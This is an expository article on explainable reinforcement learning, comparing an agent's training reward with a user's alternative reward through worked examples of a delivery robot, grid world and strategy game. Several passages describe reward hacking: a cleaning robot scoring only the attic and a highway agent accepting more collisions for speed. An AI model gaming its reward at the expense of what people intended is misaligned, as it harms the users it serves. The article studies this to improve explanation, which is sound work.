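# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent's choices when the user asks about a different reward

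## The agent's reward and the reward behind the user's question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. Engineers use the method for games, robots, driving, stock trading and medical treatment plans. Many agents are neural networks, so people can't directly see why they made a decision. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that aims to make agents' decisions understandable to people.

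A user who asks the typical question in this field, "why did the agent do that?", often has in mind an outcome other than the agent's reward. For example, someone who watches a delivery robot cross a patch of ice wants to know about falls, but a fall may be only one small penalty among several in the robot's reward. Two rewards therefore matter. The agent's reward, R, is the numerical signal used in training, and an alternative reward, R', scores the outcome the user asks about. An explanation that the action was expected to earn more R than the others can be correct without answering the user's question.

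### States, actions and returns

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. A policy, π, is the rule that gives the agent's action, or its action probabilities, in each state. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021), a paper on using pictures to answer users' questions about an agent, defines the return as the total reward over a run, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor once for every step before it. A factor of 1 means no discounting. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 20 counts for about 14.6 on the fourth step and about 9.6 on the eighth.

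Returns usually depend partly on chance, so comparing policies requires their expected return, the average over all the ways a run could go. The value of a policy, V(π), is its expected return from the start. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following a given policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

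Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork. It can take 4 steps over ice or 8 steps on dry ground, and the two routes do not rejoin. The reward is −1 for each step and +20 for delivery. On the ice, there is also a 0.1 chance of a slip at some point after the first step, which gives a reward of −10 but does not prevent the delivery. Rewards are not discounted. The expected return is 20 − 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 15 over the ice and 20 − 8 = 12 on dry ground, so a robot that maximises this reward takes the ice.

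The immediate rewards don't explain the agent's choice, because the first step gives a reward of −1 on either route. The routes differ only in their later rewards. This is common in reinforcement learning, so a question about a single action is usually a question about the futures that the possible actions lead to.

### Why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened tend to have an alternative in mind. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, and reports that why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?" even when the speaker leaves Q unsaid. P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected instead. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but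 a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

The philosopher Peter Lipton made this into a rule, the difference condition. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton tests the rule on the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains the choice unless Oxford invited him too. Lewis's wish to be where he had good friends does not explain it, because he also had good friends at Oxford. Philosophers still disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive, a dispute that Shan reviews in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*. The dispute matters little for a user who asks "why the ice rather than the dry path?", because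 the question names the foil.

The answer "because the ice had the higher Q-value" is true, but an agent of this kind always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If the robot had gone the dry way, the answer would have been the same with the names swapped. Like Lewis's wish for friends, the rule of picking the highest Q-value would also have been a cause of the foil.

The two Q-values differ, 15 against 12, but each is a sum, and the user cannot see what went into it. A return of 15 fits both the icy route and a five-step route with no ice. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* that a single number does not show when the agent expects its rewards or which rewards they are. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves that the future states behind a Q-value cannot, in general, be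 recovered from the Q-values of an agent trained in the ordinary way.

A better answer considers each part of the sum separately. Delivery earns 20 on both routes, so it doesn't explain the choice between them. Similarly, in an example from *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), someone who asks why a barn caught fire learns nothing from hearing that there was oxygen in it. The icy route saves 4 points in steps and loses 1 point in expected slips. The saving is the kind of cause that the difference condition requires. The risk of slipping is also a difference between the routes, but it counts against the icy route. Lipton leaves open how his account should treat several differences when some favor the choice and others count against it. For an agent that adds up rewards, the answer is definite because the reward function fixes the weights.

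Lipton also concedes that the account works smoothly only where there are two actual instances to compare, such as one patient who fell ill and another who did not. The robot took only one route, so somebody has to calculate the other or run it in a simulator before comparing the two.

### Two policies under two rewards

The answer "4 points saved, 1 point lost" still uses the agent's reward. The user's worry about slips can be expressed as a different reward, R', which gives −1 for each slip and 0 for everything else. A foil policy, π', represents the user's alternative, in this case the dry route. Evaluating both the agent's policy and π' under each reward gives four values.

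| | Ice route (π) | Dry route (π') |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the agent's reward R | 15 | 12 |
| Value under the alternative reward R' | −0.1 | 0 |

Two differences summarise the table. The agent's price is the return under R that the agent would lose by following the foil policy:

V_R(π) − V_R(π') = 15 − 12 = 3

The user's loss is the return under R' that the user loses because the agent follows its own policy:

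V_R'(π') − V_R'(π) = 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1

Crossing the ice earns the robot 3 more points per trip but causes one slip in every ten trips. This answer includes both the outcome the user asked about and the reason the agent did not avoid it.

Research on reward hacking, where an agent scores well on an imperfect stand-in for what its designers wanted, makes the same comparison of two policies under two rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the canonical definition. In one example from the 2022 paper, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns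 the robot 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen instead earns the robot nothing and is worth 2 to the owner. If the owner is the user, switching from the first policy to the second lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises the value to the user by 1.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, two reward functions avoid this kind of conflict only in trivial cases, for instance when one of them is constant. So for almost any concern a user has, the two rewards will disagree on some pair of policies, and knowing this tells the user little. It is more useful to tell the user how much each reward would change if the agent switched to the foil they have in mind.

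When both quantities are positive, the agent's reward conflicts with the user's concern. If the agent's loss from switching to the foil is negative, the foil would have been better even by the agent's own reward, and the agent chose as it did because training fell short. This can happen because, as Skalse and colleagues note, reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not optimal. If the user's loss is zero or negative, the agent already does at least as well as the foil on the user's own measure, so the worry behind the question was misplaced.

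The agent's gain of 3 and the user's loss of 0.1 can't be compared directly, because the gain is in points and the loss is in slips. If the user scored each slip at −10, the loss would be 1. The ratio is still useful as an exchange rate. If an engineer added R' to the agent's reward with some weight, the robot would switch to the dry route once that weight exceeded 3 / 0.1 = 30 points per slip. The original reward already subtracts 10 points per slip, so the robot switches once the total penalty exceeds 40. The direct calculation gives the same threshold, since the ice route returns 16 minus a tenth of the slip penalty, which is less than the dry route's 12 when the penalty exceeds 40.

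"The robot would have taken the dry route if the penalty for a slip had been more than 40" is an objective counterfactual, a statement of which change in the agent's priorities would have changed its choice. The robot would also have taken the dry route if the penalty for each step had been less than 0.25, but that counterfactual isn't about slips. Both hold only for a choice between these two routes. If there were a third, partly icy route, the robot might abandon the icy route at a lower slip penalty but take the third route instead of the dry one the user had in mind.

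Comparing Q-values also depends on the routes not rejoining. Suppose that after one step on dry ground the robot could step back to the fork. The Q-value of the dry step assumes that the robot takes that one step and then follows its own policy, which would turn back because crossing the ice returns 14 from there, against 13 for carrying on. The Q-value of the dry step would then be 13, and the chance of a slip would still be 0.1. A user who compared Q-values would conclude that the dry step lowers the return by 2 points and prevents no slips. This is correct for one dry step, but the user asked about the dry route, and answering that requires evaluating the foil policy all the way to the delivery.

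### Re-scoring and re-optimising

The values under R' can come from two different procedures. Re-scoring evaluates the agent's existing policy with R' and trains nothing new. Skalse and colleagues write the value of a policy as a sum over all pairs of states and actions. Each term is the reward for the pair times how often the policy is expected to reach it, with later visits discounted. Those expected visits depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so anyone who has them can compute the policy's value under a different reward. In practice, an engineer might count the slips in recorded trips, which for the robot gives about one in ten.

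Re-scoring shows how the agent does on the user's own measure, but not whether anything better was possible. A robot that slips on one trip in ten might be doing badly, or as well as any robot could in that weather. To find out, the user needs re-optimising, which means finding the policy that is best for R'. That can take a full new training run, and since training often stops short of the best policy, the result is an estimate of what was achievable.

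Re-optimising for R' alone can also produce a foil that nobody wants. If the robot could wait at the fork forever without penalty, it would never slip, so waiting would be just as good under R' as the dry route. But the parcel would never arrive, so the agent would lose 15 under R by switching to this foil, instead of 3. The user's loss is 0.1 in both cases. A sensible fix is to choose, among the policies that are best for R', the one with the highest return under R, and in any case to tell the user which foil policy the agent's loss refers to.

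Getting R' from the user is also difficult. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) observes that a reward written by a person reflects that person's beliefs about how the agent will act. In its example, a supervisor is mistaken about what certain buttons do, and no reward function would both lead the agent to the outcome the supervisor wants and look right to the supervisor. An R' built from a one-sentence complaint is a guess about what the user cares about, so the explanation's relevance depends on how accurate that guess is.

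Rachum and colleagues describe an agent trained to drive on a simulated four-lane highway. At each step it loses 1 for a collision and gains up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. In the first million steps of training it learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and the survival figure rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps survival had reached 0.85. After that the agent learned to speed up. It had more collisions, but the extra speed added more reward than the collisions took away. This is a complete explanation in terms of R. For a user who asks about crashes, the policy from around four million steps would make a convenient foil, because it already exists. Re-scoring it and the final policy with −1 per collision would give the user's loss without any new training, though there might be a better policy for avoiding crashes that this agent never found.

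### Training reward, learned values and inferred reward

The robot's choice follows from what it learned, not directly from R as the example has assumed so far. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes Q-learning, a standard algorithm, as learning an approximation of the best Q-values by moving its current estimate, after each sampled step, a little towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. If the sample is unlucky, the estimate is off. Suppose the robot crossed the ice ten times in training, slipped five times, and judged the ice by that record. Its estimate for the ice would be 20 − 4 − 5 = 11, below the 12 of the dry route, so it would take the dry route even though R favours the ice.

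An explanation calculated from R would then account for a choice the robot did not make. The opposite error, a false explanation of a choice the robot did make, is harder to notice. A robot that never slipped in training would value the ice at 16 and cross it. Crossing is the right choice under R, but it would be false to explain that the robot had weighed a 0.1 risk of slipping. Miller distinguishes a justification, which shows why a decision is good, from an explanation of how the decision came about. Values calculated from the true reward and the true environment give a justification, but they explain the agent's choice only as far as its learned values agree with them.

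People also use "the agent's reward" to mean a third quantity, the reward that best fits its behaviour. Researchers infer this reward when they do not know or do not trust the training reward; *IR³* (2026), for example, reconstructs a reward from a language model's outputs. Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. A robot that crosses the ice could have any penalty per slip below 40. A robot that takes the dry path could have a high penalty per slip, or it could have a low one and be bad at planning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats estimating the reward and the planning method as a joint problem, which a preference for simple hypotheses does not solve.

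### When no sum of rewards fits the user's target

The scheme of four values assumes that R' exists, meaning that somebody can write the user's concern as a reward to be added up over time. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis claims that this is possible for every goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. A person's preferences must satisfy the four classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth means that putting the same experience before two possible futures can scale the strength of the preference between them only by a factor that depends on that experience alone.

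Limits are the most common targets that fail this test, and users often think in limits. Suppose the delivery robot's user wants the highest return possible with at most 0.05 slips per trip on average. The best policy is to toss a coin and take the ice half the time, which gives an average of 0.05 slips and a return of 13.5. No reward function makes this policy better than every other. Under any reward, the value of the coin toss is the average of the two routes' values, so it can never beat the better route. At best, the coin toss and the two routes all tie, as they do when the penalty for a slip is 40. Crossing the ice every time then counts as equally good, even though it breaks the limit.

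Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, raised problems with limits of this type as a challenge to the reward hypothesis, and Bowling and colleagues agree that such problems can violate the axioms of independence and continuity. They construct a case in which a person with such a limit prefers one option to another, but reverses that preference when each option is mixed half and half with the same third one. Such limits also arise in ordinary goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within what it can survive.

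Adding history to the state can fix other failures. A user who is relaxed about a first slip but very unhappy about a second cannot express this with a reward that depends only on the current step, unless the state includes a count of earlier slips. Bowling and colleagues show that the same kind of fix works for one goal that penalises variance. In their example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first reward, and an agent can make that choice only if the state records the first reward.

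Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. They found that in each class, a single reward that depends only on the current step cannot express most of the tasks.

Explanation is only partly affected, because only half of the scheme depends on R' being a reward. An engineer can still measure the slip rate, the variance or the share of weeks with two slips for both policies and report the difference as the user's loss. Finding a foil policy that is best by such a measure becomes harder, since standard algorithms need a reward to maximise. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that, for some of these targets, algorithms that track the whole distribution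 of returns instead of the average can find such a policy where redesigning the reward cannot.

### How much research explains objectives

Few researchers have tried to explain the agent's objective. Rachum and colleagues pooled the papers from three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and sorted them by what they explain. They counted 192 papers that explain a whole policy, 105 that explain single actions, 17 that explain the learning process and 11 that explain particular runs. They counted 3 that explain objectives, with questions such as "What is the agent optimizing?"

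The figure probably understates the existing work, because only one of the three surveys has a category for objectives. Another, by Saulières, sorts more than 250 papers into policies, sequences and actions, so a method that explains an action through the rewards behind it goes under actions. Rachum and colleagues themselves list a paper on splitting the reward into parts as an example of explaining actions. But the objectives category is also narrower than the user's problem. It covers questions about what the agent's reward is, while a user with a different outcome in mind needs that reward compared with another one.

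There is some evidence that the usual explanations do not convey even the agent's own reward. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

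People who saw a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training were right 53.0% of the time. Those given a description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps were right 34.9% of the time, but most of that advantage came from the goal of losing a life, which people could identify from the sign because it was the only goal with negative rewards. People were right 28.7% of the time with a sentence naming the agent's next action, and 22.5% with an image highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced that action. The two explanations that showed something of the agent's future did better than the two that dealt only with its next action. This is consistent with the example of the robot at the fork, where the first step on either route carries the same penalty. Participants judged their own understanding poorly, and with the sentence about the next action,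 they were wrong more often the more confident they felt.

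## A grid world agent that turns the user's question into an added reward

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO proposed a way to turn a user's question into a foil policy that can be compared with the agent's own policy. They add a reward for the actions the user asked about, derive the foil policy from the result, simulate both policies and report how the consequences differ.

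### Naming what happens in the grid

The example is a small grid. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach a goal at the top right, moving one tile up, down, left or right at a time. The grid also contains a forest, some traps and a monster. The traps and the monster are in one area, and the monster starts moving towards the agent when the agent enters that area. A run ends early if the agent steps into a trap or onto a tile next to the monster. Each move has a small chance of having a different effect from the one intended. The agent receives a small penalty for each step, a slightly larger one for a forest tile, a large one for a trap or the monster, and a large positive reward for the goal.

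Traps and the monster carry the same penalty, so a user worried about the monster could not tell from the agent's expected rewards which one it was avoiding. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore add two translations. One turns each state into named concepts, such as "next to a forest" or "next to a wall". The other turns a situation and an action into outcomes: at the goal, in a trap, next to the monster or in the forest. An engineer can train classifiers for this while the agent is still exploring. The agent keeps learning from the original states and rewards.

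The user's concern can be expressed as a reward on these outcomes. For example, an alternative reward R' could give −1 for each run that ends next to the monster, which separates the monster from the traps. But the engineer chooses the list of outcomes in advance, and the explanation can only include outcomes on that list.

The concepts also need enough detail. Van der Waa and colleagues first define the outcome classifier as receiving only the concepts and the action. If the concept is "next to a trap", without a direction, a step to the right may or may not end in the trap, so the classifier can only give a probability. Their later equation avoids this problem by using the full state instead.

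### From a question to a foil policy

In the paper's example, the user asks why the agent moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. This foil is a rule that covers many steps, so comparing the Q-values of "up" and "right" in the first state would not answer the question.

Van der Waa and colleagues prefer a foil policy that still chooses actions in the agent's usual way to one that forces the agent to follow the user's rule, because it shows how this agent would behave if it favoured the user's route. The agent can also depart from the rule when that leads to a better result later. If there is a trap on the way to the wall, a forced agent would walk into it, and the user would learn only that the literal instruction was a bad one. An agent that steps around the trap and then continues to the right gives the user's idea a fairer test. However, the simulated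 route may differ from the one in the question, so the explanation should describe the route the agent took in the simulation.

They build the foil policy by adding two sets of Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the agent's learned Q-values, and Q_I holds extra value for the actions in the question. The foil policy π' selects actions from the sum, Q_f. Q_I comes from an added reward, R_I, for moving right where there is no wall on the right and for moving up where there is one. The aim is that the user's action a_f should end up with a higher value than the agent's own action a_t had:

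Q_f(s, a_f) > Q_t(s, a_t)

R_I scores only how closely the agent follows the user's route, and is separate from the alternative reward R'. It is a tool for finding a foil policy, which an engineer can then evaluate under R'.

Two settings limit how far the added reward reaches. The first is a weight that shrinks with the distance d from the state where the user asked the question:

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

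If σ is 2 tiles, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 at two tiles, 0.02 at four and almost 0 at six, so the foil policy gradually returns to the agent's own policy. The second setting, λ_f, is a separate discount factor for Q_I. According to van der Waa and colleagues, a λ_f of 0 forces the user's action near the start. A value near 1 lets the agent take other actions if they create more chances to perform the user's action later.

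### Checking the added reward

The formula they print for the added reward is:

R_I(s_i, a_f) = (λ_f / λ) × w(s_i, s_t) × [R(s_i, a_f) − R(s_i, a_t)] × (1 + ε)

Here s_t is the state where the user asked the question, s_i is a later state in the simulation, λ is the agent's own discount factor and ε is a positive margin. The bracket contains the difference in immediate rewards, but the stated aim concerns Q-values.

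The formula fails for the delivery robot that chooses between ice and dry ground. The first step has a reward of −1 on either route, so the bracket is 0, and the later dry steps add no bonus either. Q_f therefore equals Q_t, and the supposed foil policy crosses the ice just as the agent does. Most tiles in the grid world have the same problem, because ordinary steps all have the same reward. If the user's action leads into the forest and the agent's does not, the bracket is negative, and the formula penalises the action it should encourage.

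Reversing the subtraction would correct the sign, but the result at the fork would still be 0. The discount factor causes another contradiction, because setting λ_f = 0 should force the user's action but instead makes the whole expression 0 everywhere.

The text around the formula suggests a correction, since it says that the added reward has to compensate for the action the agent learned to prefer. For that, the bonus must exceed the gap in Q-values:

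Q_I(s, a_f) > Q_t(s, a_t) − Q_t(s, a_f)

At the fork, the gap in Q-values is 15 − 12 = 3. A bonus of 3.3 would raise the dry route to 15.3 and make the robot take it. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), which covers redesigning rewards to steer an agent towards particular policies, uses the same kind of gap in one of its proofs. When two policies differ in a single state, the difference in their values is the gap in Q-values there multiplied by how often the agent visits that state.

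Van der Waa and colleagues also give a second condition, that Q_I multiplied by ε should exceed the Q-value of the agent's own action. With ε = 0.1, this would require a bonus of more than 150 at the fork, although any bonus above 3 is enough there.

Suppose again that the robot can turn back after one dry step. The gap is then 2 at the fork (15 against 13) and 1 after the first dry step (14 against 13). The robot needs a bonus in both places to complete the dry route, and the two gaps add up to 3, which is the total extra reward it needs to take that route. Without discounting, an engineer who builds the foil with the corrected bonus gets this total as a by-product.

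The distance weight can still undo the correction. With λ_f = 0 and ε = 0.1, the weighted bonus exceeds the gap only where the weight is above 0.91, within about 0.31σ of the start. If σ is 2 tiles, the agent leaves the user's route after one step unless its own policy follows the same route from there. To keep the agent on the route up to a distance of σ, ε must exceed 1.72.

A high λ_f can cause the opposite problem. If the robot gets a bonus of 2.2 for the first dry step and 1.1 for the second, and we ignore the distance weight, then carrying on after the first dry step is worth 13 + 1.1 = 14.1. Turning back is worth 14 plus the discounted chance to collect the first bonus again, which comes to at least 15.98 with λ_f = 0.9. The robot would therefore walk back and forth at the fork, creating more chances to perform the user's action but never delivering the parcel. With λ_f = 0, turning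 back is worth only 14, so the robot carries on.

### Comparing the consequences

Once there is a foil policy, the simulation runs both the agent's policy and the foil policy from the state in the question for a fixed number of steps. It uses the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which a separate model can learn if they are unknown. The classifiers translate every step into concepts and outcomes. The explanation lists the concepts and outcomes that occur under the agent's policy but not under the foil policy. A sentence template turns this list into text.

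This one-sided difference can leave out the reason for the agent's choice. Suppose the agent's route crosses the forest and the user's route passes the monster. A list of the consequences unique to the agent's route would include the forest but not the monster, so the user would learn about a drawback of the choice but not the danger it avoids. Van der Waa and colleagues offer the symmetric difference, which lists the unique consequences of both routes, as a more extensive explanation. In a case like this, the user needs at least that much to understand the choice.

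How the simulation treats chance matters even more. One option the paper gives is to follow only the most likely transition at each step. The most likely trip over the ice has no slips, so neither list would include slips, and a user who asked about them would see no difference between the routes. The paper's other option, a Markov chain, keeps the probabilities and would show the 0.1 slips per trip.

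Sets also discard quantities. A route with five forest tiles and a route with one can produce the same entry, which then cancels out when the sets are compared. The templates also leave out rewards, so the user does not learn how much reward the agent would lose by taking the user's route. The same simulations could provide that amount, as well as how much the agent's route loses under the user's reward.

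Later researchers mostly simulate the foil more directly. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) force a single action, let the agent follow its own policy for a few more steps (seven in their studies) and show the result next to what the agent did. This needs no added reward, but it answers a question about only one action. If the agent then turned back, the user would not see the consequences of the route they asked about.

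In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the user's alternative policy as code. Their system runs this code in a simulator for a set period and then returns control to the agent. They tried it on four connected water tanks, where an agent controls two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. At one point, the level in one of these lower tanks first moved in the wrong direction. Simulating the opposite pump behaviour removed this effect in that tank but worsened both the effect in the other tank and overall control. For someone watching only the first tank, this answer shows both the gain on their own measure and the loss under the agent's reward.

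However, the user still has to describe the alternative behaviour. Kim and colleagues leave for future work questions that start from a desired outcome, such as what would happen if the agent maximised only one component of its reward. Answering them would mean re-optimising for R' instead of asking the user for a route.

### What 82 people preferred

Van der Waa and colleagues ran an online pilot study with 82 participants, using example explanations they had prepared for the grid world. Some explanations were about the next action and others about the whole policy. Some listed all consequences, while others gave only the contrast with the second-best action or policy. Participants saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one that helped them most to understand the agent's behaviour. Afterwards they said which properties had guided their choices: length, amount of information, actions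 or strategies, and short-term or distant consequences.

People preferred explanations that dealt with the agent's policy and gave ample information. This fits the argument that a question about one action is usually about the future it leads to. But the researchers point out that the best next action was mostly obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. They report which properties people named, but not how often people preferred a contrastive explanation to a complete one.

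The study measured preference rather than understanding, since participants did not have to predict what the agent would do or say what it was trying to achieve. The foils were second-best options rather than participants' own questions, so the study did not test the step from a question to a foil policy. The paper also does not report a run of the full method on a standard benchmark, which it lists as future work. Such a run would probably have exposed the problem with the printed formula.

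Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, did test prediction. Participants memorised a simple policy for moving through a maze, then used a decision tree to predict another agent's moves. The tree was either complete, giving the agent's action in every case, or contrastive, giving it only where it differed from the memorised policy. People were faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was the smaller one. The contrastive tree never did significantly better, even when it was about half the size of the complete tree.

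The results come from the 51 of 87 participants who passed the practice questions. The contrastive trees gave no consequences or reasons, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether those help. It suggests that keeping a second policy in mind takes effort, although this may be easier for a user who asks about their own foil than for someone who has just memorised one.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports more favourable evidence from a study of agents that reason with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The typical contrastive explanation did not get longer as the full explanation grew. Participants trusted the system more and felt they understood it better, but whether they preferred contrastive explanations depended on the scenario. Self-assessed understanding is weak evidence, because people judged their own understanding badly in the Ms. Pacman experiment.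 The paper also recommends making sure that the foil matches what the user expected, for example by letting the user specify it.

### Changing the world until the agent does what the user expected

Another approach keeps the reward the same and looks for a change in the environment that would make the agent behave as the user expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a taxi that has to collect a passenger. An observer expects the taxi to drive straight to the passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The explaining program changes its model of the environment so that the taxi can drive through walls, then retrains the taxi. The taxi still makes the detour, so the walls are not the reason. The program then removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi again. Now the taxi goes straight to the passenger,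 which suggests that the observer did not know it needed fuel.

Each such change is a transform, which turns one Markov decision process into another. The observer's expectation is a partial policy that gives the expected action in some of the states. A sequence of transforms counts as an explanation if the agent's new policy matches the expected action in all of those states. The best explanation changes the environment least, which Finkelstein and colleagues measure by the number of single elements changed. The transforms must also mean something to the observer, because some mapping of states and actions can make any policy match any other.

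The program searches through sequences of transforms in order of increasing distance from the original environment. The simplest version trains a new policy for every sequence it tries, which takes a lot of computation. A faster version starts from the existing policy and concentrates on the states that the transform affects. The fastest version also tests transforms in groups and skips the members of any group that makes no difference as a whole. In 12 environments the simplest search matched the expected behaviour best, but in one of them it took more than seven times as long as the fastest. The fastest version still matched at least 84% of the expected actions in every single-agent environment. The expected behaviour came from a planner working with an incomplete model, such as one without the fuel limit, and no people took part in the experiments.

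Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested a related idea with 70 people. They trained a model to work backwards from the result of an action to the situation before it. Given an action the user expected, the model generates a picture of the surroundings in which the agent would have chosen it. Participants watched agents fail to make coffee in a game world after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. They picked the cause from 16 combinations, and were right 64.86% of the time with the pictures and 26.52% without them.

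This test of understanding favoured the explanations. Participants had to find what had changed in a scene, and the researchers had deliberately overfitted each agent to one layout, so a picture of what the agent expected closely resembled the scene before the change.

A related method in robot planning corrects the person's model instead of changing the agent's environment. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls this model reconciliation and defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model too.

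These methods work well when the user was wrong about the world, as the taxi's observer was about the fuel. But the delivery robot's user may know how slippery the ice is and think slips deserve a larger penalty than the robot's reward gives them. The robot would take the dry route if the chance of a slip rose from 0.1 to above 0.4 or, as before, if the penalty rose from 10 to above 40.

Making slips more likely or penalising them more heavily would each produce the route the user expected. The first change would suggest that the user had overestimated the danger of the ice. The second is an objective counterfactual, and shows how much more weight the robot would have to give to slips. Finkelstein and colleagues' general definition of a transform would allow a change to the reward, but the five types they tested change states and actions. Since both changes lead to the same route, a program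 given only that route cannot determine which explanation the user needs. Someone has to ask whether the user thinks slips are more likely than they are, or considers them worse than the penalty in the robot's reward implies.

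## A strategy game agent whose reward is split into named parts

Somebody had to split the return by hand to tell the delivery robot's user that the ice saves 4 points in steps and loses 1 point in expected slips. Reward decomposition makes this split part of training. Engineers write the reward as a sum of named parts, and the agent learns a Q-value for each part and uses their sum to choose actions.

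Researchers originally split rewards this way to speed up learning. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues used named reward types to explain decisions in programs where the programmer leaves some choices open and reinforcement learning fills them in. In the 2019 paper *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues developed a general method for explaining why an agent prefers one action to another. Several of the same researchers also tested reward decomposition on people, using a small strategy game.

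### One Q-value for each part

If C is the set of parts, the reward for taking action a in state s is:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

An expected return is a sum of expected rewards, so the Q-values of a policy π split in the same way:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a)

Q_c^π(s, a) is the expected return from part c alone if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The policy has to be the same for every part.

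The delivery robot's reward has three parts: delivery, time and slips. Their Q-values are (20, −4, −1) for the ice and (20, −8, 0) for the dry route. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the difference between two such lists a reward difference explanation, or RDX, and draw it as a bar chart. For the ice against the dry route it is:

(20, −4, −1) − (20, −8, 0) = (0, +4, −1)

Both routes earn the delivery reward, so it drops out of the RDX, as Lipton's difference condition requires. In this simple case the RDX also contains both quantities the user needs. Its entries sum to 3, which is the reward the agent would lose by switching to the dry route. The slips entry is −1, and dividing it by the penalty of 10 per slip gives the user's loss, which is 0.1 more slips per trip on the agent's route.

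Many rewards already consist of parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward adds up more than ten components, including kills, deaths and net worth. If the reward code returns only one number, a language model can try to split it into parts. Kim and colleagues give the model the Python code of the reward function and a short description of the system, and ask for a new function that returns the parts separately, along with a list of their names.

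An engineer can check such a split by running both functions and comparing the totals. The names are harder to check because a penalty of 1 per step could go under "time" or "battery use" without changing the totals. The same problem arises when researchers split a language model's inferred reward into features.

The bars also show only outcomes included in the reward. If the robot's reward doesn't include noise, there is no bar for noise, even if the user cares about it.

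### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

A reward with ten parts produces ten bars for every pair of actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the reasons needed to decide the comparison. It has a positive half, MSX+, and a negative half, MSX−.

The sizes of the negative entries in the RDX add up to d, the total disadvantage that the chosen action has to overcome. MSX+ is the smallest set of positive entries whose sum exceeds d. An engineer can find it by adding positive entries, largest first, until the sum exceeds d. For the robot, d is 1 and the time entry is 4, so MSX+ contains only the time entry.

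MSX− shows why every reason in MSX+ is needed. Removing the smallest reason from MSX+ leaves a sum v, and MSX− is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds v. Suppose the differences are +5, +4, +1, −3 and −3. The total disadvantage is 6, so MSX+ contains the 5 and the 4. Without the 4, the sum is 5. Both negative differences are needed to exceed 5, so both go into MSX−. The user can then see that the advantage of 5 alone would not have been enough.

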